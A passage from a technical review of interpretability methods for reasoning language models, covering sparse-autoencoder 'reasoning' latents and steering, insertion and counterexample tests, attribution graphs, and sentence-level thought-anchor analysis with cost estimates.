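Of these methods, only the two kinds of adapter were used with models trained to reason, and neither study used a model that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning. None of the methods reduces the memory needed to run the model under study, and that memory is the main obstacle with R1 and Kimi.

| Method | Part of the cost it reduces | Reported saving | Largest model |
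|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder adapters, Hu, Ward and colleagues | Latents per layer | About a tenth as many active latents or fewer | 7B |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues | Labelling only | None in compute | Gemma 2 2B |
| Group-SAE, Ghilardi and colleagues | Number of dictionaries | 42.5% to 53.7% of compute | Pythia-1B |
| Starting from an existing dictionary, Kissane and colleagues | Tokens per dictionary | 160 times fewer tokens | Mistral-7B; Gemma 3 27B at Google DeepMind |
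| Switch SAE, Mudide and colleagues | Training operations per token | About 10 times less compute for the same error | Gemma 2 2B, one layer |
| Rank-1 adapters, Ward and colleagues | Width of the activations and number of latents | 448 numbers per token for the whole adapter | Qwen2.5-32B |

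## Do sparse autoencoders find reasoning features?

Dictionaries that take less compute help explain reasoning models only if researchers label the latents correctly, which is unusually hard for reasoning. A latent that activates on uncertainty about an answer and one that activates on the word "wait" can respond most strongly to nearly the same passages, because reasoning models often write "wait" when they start to recheck something. Two research groups have studied such latents and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found latents for uncertainty, exploration and reflection in a small reasoning model, and reported that amplifying them improved the model's answers. The other tested candidates in six models and found none that tracked reasoning independently of its wording.

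### ReasonScore

*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on layer 19, using 1 billion tokens split evenly between ordinary chats and R1's reasoning traces. With about 86 latents active, it accounts for 68.5% of the variation in activations.

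To find latents involved in reasoning, they began with words. They compared R1's traces with textbook-style solutions to the same problems and looked for words that were much more common in the traces. After filtering the list and checking it by hand, they kept ten: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They then scored each latent $i$ by how much of its activity falls near these cue words:

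$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

Here $D_R$ holds the activations from two tokens before each cue word to three tokens after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ holds all the others. The average activation of latent $i$ on a set is $\mu$, so each fraction is the latent's share of the dictionary's total activity there. $H_i$ measures how evenly the latent responds to the different cue words:

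$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log |R|}\sum_{r \in R} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

where $R$ is the set of ten words and $p_i(r)$ is the proportion of the latent's cue-word activity that occurs near word $r$. Galichin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7.

Suppose a latent accounts for 0.5% of all activity near cue words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten cue words, $H_i$ is 1 and the score is 0.004. If it responds equally to two words, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the score is about 0.0012. If it responds only to "wait", $H_i$ is 0 and the score is −0.001, so it ranks low.

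The group examined the 200 highest-scoring latents by hand and judged that 46 showed uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The even-response term guards against latents tied to a single word, but a latent that detects hedging words in general would still score very well. The top passages would also look like reflection, because the method selected latents that are active near words that signal reflection. The labels therefore need support from a test that doesn't depend on those words.

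### What steering with these latents achieved

Galichin and colleagues used steering as their main test. For each latent, they added its direction, scaled to twice the latent's maximum activation, throughout the response. They tried all 46 latents on MATH-500 and selected the nine that helped most and one that shortened responses. They then tested these ten on three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy, with the average reasoning trace length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

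| Latent amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

In their abstract, Galichin and colleagues report a 2.2% gain in performance and reasoning traces that are 20.5% longer. Both figures are for MATH-500 but come from different latents. Latent 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points and lengthened traces by 5%, while latent 16778 raised accuracy by 0.8 points and lengthened traces by 20.5%. Both figures are still in the abstract of the version published at AAAI in March 2026.

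The much larger gain of 13.4 points on the AIME, mentioned in the introduction, came from latent 61104. This latent made traces slightly shorter on all three benchmarks, so longer thinking can't explain the gain, if the gain is real. It amounts to four more problems solved out of 30. On MATH-500, the same latent led to nine more correct answers out of 500.

The MATH-500 gains are probably inflated, because Galichin and colleagues used the same benchmark to choose the best latents. AIME and GPQA Diamond are fairer tests, and six of the seven latents in the published table improved scores on all three benchmarks, which would be surprising if steering did nothing. But the paper doesn't report results from steering with random latents at the same strength, so the improvement may not depend on what the chosen latents represent. Oddly, the unsteered baseline scores, labelled as majority votes over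 four answers, are identical to scores labelled elsewhere in the paper as single attempts.

### Whether the latents are new in reasoning models

Galichin and colleagues also looked for these latents in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the distilled one was made from. They trained a dictionary on the base model with web text, then fine-tuned the dictionary after changing the model, the text or both. They counted a latent as present if a direction in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

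None of the 46 latents appeared with the reasoning model and web text, and only 4% appeared with the base model and reasoning traces. With both the reasoning model and reasoning traces, 60% appeared if the text was changed first and 51% if the model was changed first.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the latents are more than word detectors. The base model processed the same "wait"s and "however"s, yet its dictionary had almost none of these directions. But reasoning training could have rotated an existing direction by more than 46 degrees, making an old feature look new. Minder and colleagues showed that old features can easily look new in crosscoders. Galichin and colleagues give no comparable figures for ordinary latents, many of which might also disappear when the model or text changes.

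The group also found latents that activate most strongly on similar passages in Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. This replication is useful, but it shows little about other architectures because both reasoning models derive from Llama 3.1 8B.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to falsify labels of this kind. They call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it activates reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore", and keeps activating when the same reasoning is reworded.

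They ran their tests in 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and selection method. In each one they took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of web text, all up to 64 tokens long, and recorded each latent's highest activation in every passage. They then ranked latents by Cohen's $d$:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{other}}}{s_i}$$

The numerator is the difference between the latent's average activation on the two kinds of text, and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The top 100 latents became the candidates.

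For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most and inserted some into web text, typically three into a 64-token passage. They tried eight ways of doing this, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them and inserting short phrases. They calculated $d$ between the altered and unaltered passages and kept the largest of the eight values.

In the 14 main configurations, 44% of the 1,400 candidates showed a large shift, 12% a medium one and 18% a small one. The other 26% barely responded. The abstract's range of 45% to 90% of candidates activating after a few tokens are inserted includes small shifts and covers only the main configurations. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43% to 96%. If only large shifts count, the range for the main configurations is 23% to 66%.

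Keeping the best of eight attempts biases $d$ upward, but with 500 passages on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2. A more serious problem is that the experiment uses unaltered text as the baseline. Inserting random tokens might also disturb some latents, and the experiment has no control for this.

Averages can also make the effect look more complete than it is. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, average activation was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning, so insertion closed 94% of the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap between them. A few very active latents seem to account for much of the average.

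The candidates were also weak detectors. In Gemma 3 4B, even latents chosen to distinguish reasoning text from web text activated more strongly on a reasoning passage than on a web passage only about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The list of candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. A feature of reasoning in general should appear in the top 100 for both mathematical reasoning and general questions, but for the same model and layer, the two lists shared only 11 to 32 latents.

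### Counterexamples from a language model

Some of the remaining latents might respond to meaning rather than particular words. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to examine up to 20 of them per configuration. They gave Gemini each latent's top tokens and passages, and it proposed what the latent detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning passages meant to activate the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning meant to leave it inactive.

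A non-reasoning passage counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted if it activated the latent at less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, then gave a verdict. All 248 latents examined in the main configurations failed this test.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B activated most strongly on passages about splitting a calculation into parts. It also activated on instructions for wrapping plates separately and for ironing a shirt collar. In Gemini's interpretation, the latent detects language about handling things one at a time.

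Gemini gave 236 of the 248 verdicts with high confidence. Seven of the other 12 were about the distilled R1 model, which supplied only 40 of the latents. That model was the only reasoning model tested and accounts for two of the 22 configurations. The method may therefore be least conclusive for reasoning models, the subject of this report.

Ma and colleagues used Galichin's dictionary for that model but chose latents by Cohen's $d$ instead of ReasonScore, so they didn't directly test the 46 latents behind the earlier claims.

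Their steering check was even further from a replication, because it amplified three latents in Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model. AIME accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%, and GPQA Diamond accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. At that strength, steering probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

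### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect these failures. They imagine a reasoning activation with two parts. One is a cue that is the same every time, such as the direction for "wait". The other varies with the problem, the phrasing and the steps taken:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue direction, $a$ is its strength, and $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over $m$ other directions. The expected squared length of $g$ is 1, so $b$ sets the size of the varied part. The dictionary has exactly the right directions, all perpendicular, so it could represent everything perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

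As in the crosscoders, an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and removes any smaller than that. The cue is concentrated in one large component, so it loses little. The varied part consists of many small components, each typically of size about $b/\sqrt{m}$. As the varied part covers more directions, its components become smaller, until the penalty removes almost all of them.

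Theorem 3.1 in the paper puts an upper limit on how much of the varied part survives. As a share of its original squared size, the expected amount is at most

$$\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The limit falls very quickly once $u$ exceeds 1. The proof also contains an exact formula, which gives much lower values. With $\lambda/b = 0.2$, the results are:

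| Directions in the varied part | Upper limit on the share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If a cue is as strong as the whole varied part, it shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared size, regardless of how many directions the varied part covers. A researcher comparing reasoning with other text would then find the cue latent and little else.

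The theorem assumes that reasoning varies evenly in every direction, which is unlikely in real models. If models often check a sum or split a problem into cases, those operations could have stable directions, and the penalty would preserve them as it preserves the cue. The theorem also idealises dictionaries. Real ones have many more latents than dimensions, so they can devote single latents to common combinations. The theorem describes the best code for a fixed dictionary, not what a sparse autoencoder learns in training.

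The theorem also doesn't directly cover most of the dictionaries in the experiments. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK, but 12 of the 14 main configurations use Gemma Scope 2's JumpReLU dictionaries. JumpReLU's thresholds also remove small components, so the effect may well be similar. The theorem still shows how a dictionary could miss reasoning, but experiments are needed to test whether real dictionaries do.

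### The case for reasoning latents

Ma and colleagues' criteria are strict enough to reject latents that many researchers would find informative. A latent that responds partly to the word "wait" and partly to an actual change of approach would fail, although it might help predict what the model does next. Ma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such mixed latents.

Some of Gemini's counterexamples are also debatable. Working out how to pack china, item by item, is a kind of planning, so a latent for planning should activate on it. The paraphrases, in contrast, can lose the reasoning they should keep. In one original, the model considers how to answer a question about AI trends and recalls which areas have attracted attention. The paraphrase contains only the claim that generative AI is advancing quickly. It gives similar information without the deliberation, so a latent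 for deliberation should not activate on it. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for a model to abandon one approach and try another. A better test would use longer passages and have people check that each paraphrase still contains the reasoning.

A single latent may also be the wrong unit. If a reasoning step depends on many latents together, each one could fail the criteria even though the group would pass. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) give some evidence for this in *How does Chain of Thought Think?* They ran Pythia-2.8B, a small non-reasoning model, on school mathematics problems with and without worked examples in the prompt. Copying latent values from the runs with worked examples into the runs without them made the correct answer more likely. The useful information was spread widely across latents, not confined to those that differed most between the two conditions. Copying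 had no reliable effect in a model with 70 million parameters. The copying results are hard to interpret, however, because a separate dictionary was trained for each condition, so a latent in one need not correspond to the same-numbered latent in the other.

Cue words may themselves contribute to reasoning, which is the best reply to Ma and colleagues. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so writing "wait" makes a check more likely to follow. Galichin and colleagues tested this by preventing the distilled R1 model from writing any of their ten cue words. AIME accuracy fell from 53.3% to 20.0%, compared with 48.6% when they banned ten random words. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.6%, compared with 89.4% for the random words, and traces became about a third shorter.

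Accuracy fell much less when Hu, Ward and colleagues removed the hesitation latents from their replacement model. Some of the difference may arise because Galichin's list includes "therefore", "but" and "let me", which do more than express hesitation. Banning words also forces the model to use wording it would not otherwise have chosen. In both experiments, accuracy fell more on harder problems.

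The two main results are therefore compatible. Amplifying a latent that promotes "wait" could lead a model to check its work and score higher, even if the latent represents only the word. The steering results support the claim that such latents influence reasoning, but not the stronger claim that they represent it. Ma and colleagues provide good evidence that individual latents chosen by comparing two kinds of text don't represent reasoning, but their evidence is much weaker for sets of latents or for long reasoning traces.

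### Suppressing latents, one at a time and in sets

Two studies from August and September 2026 show how much the evidence for reasoning features depends on experimental controls. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* compared a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 in two modes, writing out its reasoning and answering directly. It trained a TopK dictionary for each mode and suppressed the three latents with the highest total activation during thinking. One of these, latent 4416, was active in passages with trial and error, and the study labels it a reasoning monitor.

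Suppressing any of the three latents made responses much longer and nearly eliminated correctly formatted final answers. Suppressing latent 28634 increased output length by 454% and made the output repetitive, with many more phrases such as "let me think". *Thinking vs. NoThinking* interprets this as the model compensating for disrupted reasoning, and concludes that reasoning and formatting depend on shared features.

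A simpler explanation is that the suppression damaged the model. Latents with the highest total activation are likely to be ones the model uses for almost everything. The study reports no suppression of random latents, or of equally active ones unrelated to reasoning, so its results fit both explanations. It also measures repetition by dividing the number of different words by the total, a ratio that tends to fall as any text gets longer.

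Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used stronger controls and tested sets of latents. They wanted to know whether a written chain of thought draws on the same internal concepts as a direct answer. For each question, they ran a model once without a chain of thought and once with one, and recorded which latents were active at the position of the answer. They then removed the latents active in both runs from the direct run and measured the change in the answer's probability:

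$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $r$ is the original activation and $r'$ is the activation without the shared latents. They tested five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families on four sets of questions, using public dictionaries instead of training their own.

Removing the shared latents greatly reduced the probability of the answer. Removing the same number of randomly chosen latents active in only one run had almost no effect. Removing latents active only in the direct run also had almost no effect, even when Wang and colleagues matched the overall size of the change. The amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of the effect. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This supports Ma and colleagues' warning that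 correlation alone is a poor way to identify the latents a model depends on.

It is less clear what the shared latents represent. Removing the same number of the most active latents had a slightly larger effect, so the shared ones may matter mainly because they are highly active. Wang and colleagues also looked only at questions where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and only at the position of the answer. Their test shows that a direct answer depends on latents that are also active after a chain of thought, but not that the written steps produced the answer. Some of the latents that mattered had no counterpart in the text.

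### Cheap tests to publish with a dictionary

Before labelling a latent a reasoning feature, researchers should insert its top tokens into ordinary text and compare the effect with inserting random tokens into the same text. Ma and colleagues needed about an hour on one GPU to select and test 100 candidates in each configuration. The test is cheap even for the largest models. Testing 100 latents with eight kinds of insertion, each on 500 passages of 64 tokens, takes about 26 million tokens. At the speed Goodfire reported for Kimi K2 Thinking, this would take half an hour on one eight-GPU node and cost about $16 at Amazon's February 2026 price for H100s.

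Latents that pass should then be tested on paraphrases and counterexamples, which took Ma and colleagues about two more hours per configuration. People should check at least a sample of the paraphrases, since a language model may remove the reasoning along with the wording. Repeating the selection on a different reasoning dataset takes little extra time and would show whether the latent is related to reasoning outside mathematics.

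Steering takes more compute, because the model has to write full responses. Generating four answers to each MATH-500 problem takes about 7.8 million tokens per latent, roughly 30 times as many as the insertion test processes. Researchers should therefore steer only with latents that have passed the tests that need less compute, and use some of the compute budget on random latents matched for strength. They should measure the gain on a different benchmark from the one they used to select the latents. They should also try several steering strengths, since R1 sometimes returned to its normal behaviour when Goodfire steered it harder. Training the same dictionary on a model with random weights is a further control, but takes as much compute as training the original.

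A latent that fails the insertion test can still be useful. For example, researchers can label it a detector of hesitation words and use it to shorten responses or to find where in a long trace the model may be changing its approach.

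## Following a long reasoning trace: attribution graphs and thought anchors

Even a well-tested latent describes only one layer at one token, but a reasoning model reaches its answer over thousands of tokens. To explain the answer, researchers must find which earlier parts of the trace it depended on. The number of possible links grows with the square of the trace's length, so longer traces are harder to analyse even when the model is small. A trace of 150 sentences contains about 11,000 pairs of an earlier and a later sentence, while one of 1,500 contains about 1.1 million.

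Two methods from 2025 address this problem at very different levels of detail. Attribution graphs trace the computation behind a single token through the model's layers. Thought-anchor analysis identifies whole sentences that change the conclusion the reasoning reaches.

### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can each contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. With $x^\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents and the estimated MLP output are

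$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell) \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Substituting these estimates for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents. Its top next-token prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts where the original model's prediction was correct but had less than 80% confidence.

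Those errors are too large for studying a particular prompt, so the team builds a local replacement model for each one. They add the missing error back at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws from each earlier one, at their values from the original run, along with the scaling factors in the normalisation steps. The output then matches the original exactly, and the input to each latent becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

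$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier latent and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that is fixed for this prompt. If three latents with activations of 2, 3 and 1 feed a fourth through weights of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2, they contribute 0.6, 0.9 and −0.2. The fourth gets an input of 1.3 and activates if that exceeds its threshold. Working backwards in this way from one output token gives a graph that reaches the tokens of the prompt.

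In one example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through latents for the first letter of its word to latents that promote "DAG".

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, the team rescales the incoming edges of each node so that their absolute values add up to 1, and then sums the strength of all paths between nodes:

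$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. A graph for another acronym shrank to 55 nodes.

Training the transcoder is the expensive part. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes 210 H100-hours for a transcoder with 2 million latents on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 for one with 5 million on the 9B model. At Amazon's February 2026 price, these would cost about $800 and $15,000. The same transcoder can be reused for any number of prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a library that builds attribution graphs for popular open models, and Neuronpedia has published replications by researchers from five organisations.

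### What the graphs leave out

A graph can be incomplete because the transcoder misses part of the computation. The missing part appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output led back to the prompt tokens, compared with 37% with an ordinary transcoder at each layer. In a graph for a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

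The local replacement model can also reach the right output through different internal steps from the original model. To check for this, the team switched off latents in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts the rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence for the main links. But when they perturbed both models in the same way, the results diverged more with each later layer. The graph's links are therefore hypotheses, and each important one needs its own test.

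More fundamentally, freezing attention means the graph can't show why the model attends to one token rather than another. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this gap made the graph essentially useless.

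Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying their activations through a fixed matrix, $W_{QK}$. If a sparse autoencoder has split both activations into latents, the score splits into pairs of latents:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

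Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the latent activations at the attending token and the attended token, and each $d$ is a latent's direction. Large terms show which latents led the head to attend to that token. In the "Sally" example, some heads attended to the name of an aunt or uncle. When the team removed the matching latents from those heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensate when one stops attending.

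The method explains individual attention scores better than it explains where a head attends, because attention depends on how the scores for all earlier tokens compare. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowered the scores of the others, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find such effects. Their graphs also rely on residual-stream dictionaries at every layer, so the contributions that pass through the MLPs are no longer exact sums.

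### Graphs over thousands of tokens

These difficulties grow with the length of the text. About 100 latents are active at each token, and building the full graph takes one backward pass through the model per active latent. A 20-token prompt therefore needs about 2,000 passes, while a 4,200-token trace needs about 420,000. Each pass also covers up to 210 times as much text, so the graph for the trace takes roughly 44,000 times as much computation. To explain which tokens a single attention head attends to from the end of that trace, the method of Kamath and colleagues would have to rank about 42 million pairs of latents.

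Ameisen and colleagues reduce the computation for longer prompts by exploring only the most influential nodes. Unexplored nodes count as errors, so a longer text requires either more computation or a less complete graph.

Each graph explains only one token, a problem that faster computation wouldn't solve. Suppose a model works out early in its trace that a number has 19 bits, checks this several times and finally answers "19". A graph for the final "19" would probably show the model copying its own conclusion. Researchers would have to find the original calculation, thousands of tokens earlier, before they could graph it. Hu, Ward and colleagues used transcoder adapters to trace one "Wait" in a solution to a competition problem, which shows that the method can work once researchers have picked a token. Other work on these graphs mostly uses short texts. *Automated circuit interpretation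 via probe prompting*, for instance, studies short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B and makes no claim about long chains of thought.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analyse reasoning traces sentence by sentence to find the steps that matter. Their main model is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. From 1,000 problems in the MATH dataset, they selected ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They then took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The 20 traces average 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

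GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories: problem setup, planning, recalling facts, computation, managing uncertainty, consolidating results, self-checking and stating the final answer. Computation was the most common, at 33% of sentences, followed by recalling facts at 20%, planning at 16% and managing uncertainty, which includes backtracking, at 14%.

Earlier studies measured a sentence's importance by forcing the model to answer immediately before and after it, and seeing how much the answer changed. Sentences that perform computations score highest on this measure. A sentence that states a plan can make the right calculation almost certain to follow, yet it changes the forced answer very little if the model still has to carry out the plan.

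Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They cut the trace just before a sentence and sample 100 rollouts, which are fresh continuations to a final answer. They do the same from just after the sentence. They then compare the two sets of answers, dropping any rollout whose new sentence means much the same as the original. The counterfactual importance of sentence $S_i$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

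where $A$ is the answer when the sentence stays, $A'$ is the answer when the model writes another sentence $T_i$ instead, and $\not\approx$ means that an embedding model rates the two sentences as dissimilar. Suppose 80% of rollouts end in the answer 19 when the sentence stays and the rest in 20, but only 40% end in 19 when it changes. The importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. If the sentence made no difference, it would be zero.

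In one problem, the model must find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. At sentence 13 the model suggests converting the number to decimal, and its expected accuracy rises sharply. Of five alternative sentences that Bogdan and colleagues list, two led to the right answer, and one of these also proposed converting to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer at that point does not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has not done the conversion yet.

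Planning and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that did computation or recalled facts. When the model resamples a calculation, it tends to write much the same one again, so there are few dissimilar rollouts to compare and the estimates are noisy. This noise probably doesn't explain the result, because it tends to push estimates of this kind upwards and affects computation most. The choice of problems matters more, because no sentence would change the answer much on a problem that the model always solves. The results therefore apply to problems near the limit of the model's ability.

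The same rollouts also show how one sentence affects another. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, the model finds a difference of 89 and writes "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence makes the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through its steps again. In this trace, the model rechecks its work without catching the mistake and ends on a wrong answer.

### Which sentences the model attends to

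A much quicker measure uses attention. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues average the attention each sentence receives from text at least four sentences later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which the team calls receiver heads, concentrate it on a few sentences. The team finds these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

The heads are fairly consistent. Their kurtosis scores on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their scores on the other half. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with a correlation of 0.60, though the correlation for randomly chosen heads was 0.45. Planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences received the most attention, and computation sentences received very little.

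To test whether the model needs these heads, the team disabled 512 of its 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64% to 28%. When they disabled other heads in the same layers as a control, it fell to 37%. The difference is statistically significant, but the control drop was still three-quarters as large. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49%, against 53% for the control, which is too close to distinguish.

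Attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the model used it, so Bogdan and colleagues also block that attention. They keep the text of the trace fixed, prevent all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measure how much the predictions for each later sentence change. This estimates the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. However, models aren't trained on text with sentences masked this way, so some of the change may come from the unfamiliar masking rather than from losing the sentence's content.

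### How far the measures agree

The three measures agree only weakly. The rank correlation between suppression and resampling averages 0.20, although it is positive in 19 of the 20 traces. It rises to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Attention from receiver heads correlates with a sentence's later effect at 0.22 under resampling and 0.19 under suppression.

Bogdan and colleagues describe this as a surprising degree of shared structure, and point out that the measures capture different kinds of influence and that resampling is noisy. This reasonably defends the general pattern, but a correlation of 0.2 is too low for one measure to replace another on a particular sentence. The measures also disagree about self-checking sentences as a category, which receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have little effect on the final answer.

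The team repeated part of the work on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also distilled from R1.

| Finding | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and uncertainty change the answer more than computation | Yes | Yes |
| Receiver heads favour planning, uncertainty and self-checking | Yes | Yes |
| Receiver heads are more common in later layers | Yes | No |
| The reasoning model concentrates attention more than its base model | Yes | No |
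| Suppression agrees with resampling | Weakly | Not tested |

The findings about sentence types carried over, but those about where the heads are and how training changed them did not. Even the successful replication is limited, because both models learned to reason from R1's traces on the kind of mathematics in the ten problems. The matching results may therefore reflect a shared writing style more than a shared way of thinking.

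### What resampling costs

For a trace of $N$ sentences with $t$ tokens each and $R$ rollouts per sentence, the model has to generate about

$$\frac{N(N+1)}{2}\, t\, R$$

tokens. The rollouts that start after one sentence also serve as the resamples of the next, so each sentence needs only one set. With 150 sentences of 25 tokens and 100 rollouts, the total is 28.3 million tokens for a trace of only 3,750.

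At the 14,000 tokens per second that Goodfire reported for Kimi, this would take 34 minutes on an eight-GPU node and cost about $18. The real time and cost would be higher, because Goodfire's model was only reading finished text, not generating it. Ten times as many traces would cost ten times as much, because rollouts, unlike a dictionary, can't be reused for other traces.

Longer traces require far more generated tokens. A trace of 32,768 tokens has about 1,300 sentences of this length, and analysing it would require generating 2.1 billion tokens, more than two-thirds as much text as Goodfire used for its entire Kimi dictionary.

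The table compares other ways of studying the same 150-sentence trace. Its entries for forced answers are based on ten tokens per answer, and its entries for patching are based on a model with 48 layers, like the 14B one.

| Method | Tokens for one trace | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 3,750 | Reading |
| Forced answers, 100 per sentence | 150,000 | Generating |
| Suppressing attention to each sentence | 280,000 | Reading |
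| Patching each sentence at each layer, text fixed | 14 million | Reading |
| Resampling, 100 rollouts per sentence | 28 million | Generating |
| Patching each sentence at each layer, 100 rollouts | 1.4 billion | Generating |

Activation patching is also awkward on reasoning traces because two traces are hard to align. The prompts in the Mary and John example match word for word apart from the names, so every activation has a counterpart, but two attempts at a mathematics problem rarely match beyond their first few sentences. The model may also write something quite different after a patch. Keeping the text fixed avoids this but measures only direct effects, while letting the model continue requires many rollouts for every patch.

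Using receiver heads to choose 15 sentences and resampling only those would cut the cost by about 90%, but with a correlation of 0.22, it would miss many important sentences. Using fewer rollouts would also save money, but it would make the estimates less precise. An accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts and 11 with 20.

### Tracing back from the outcome

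Gradients can replace many separate interventions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, introduce Integrated Policy Gradient, which borrows the mathematics of reinforcement learning but leaves the model's weights alone. For each question, the model writes three or five responses. Each response gets an advantage, $A$, by the same group comparison that DeepSeek used to train R1. The method then calculates how a change in each internal component would affect the probability of the tokens written:

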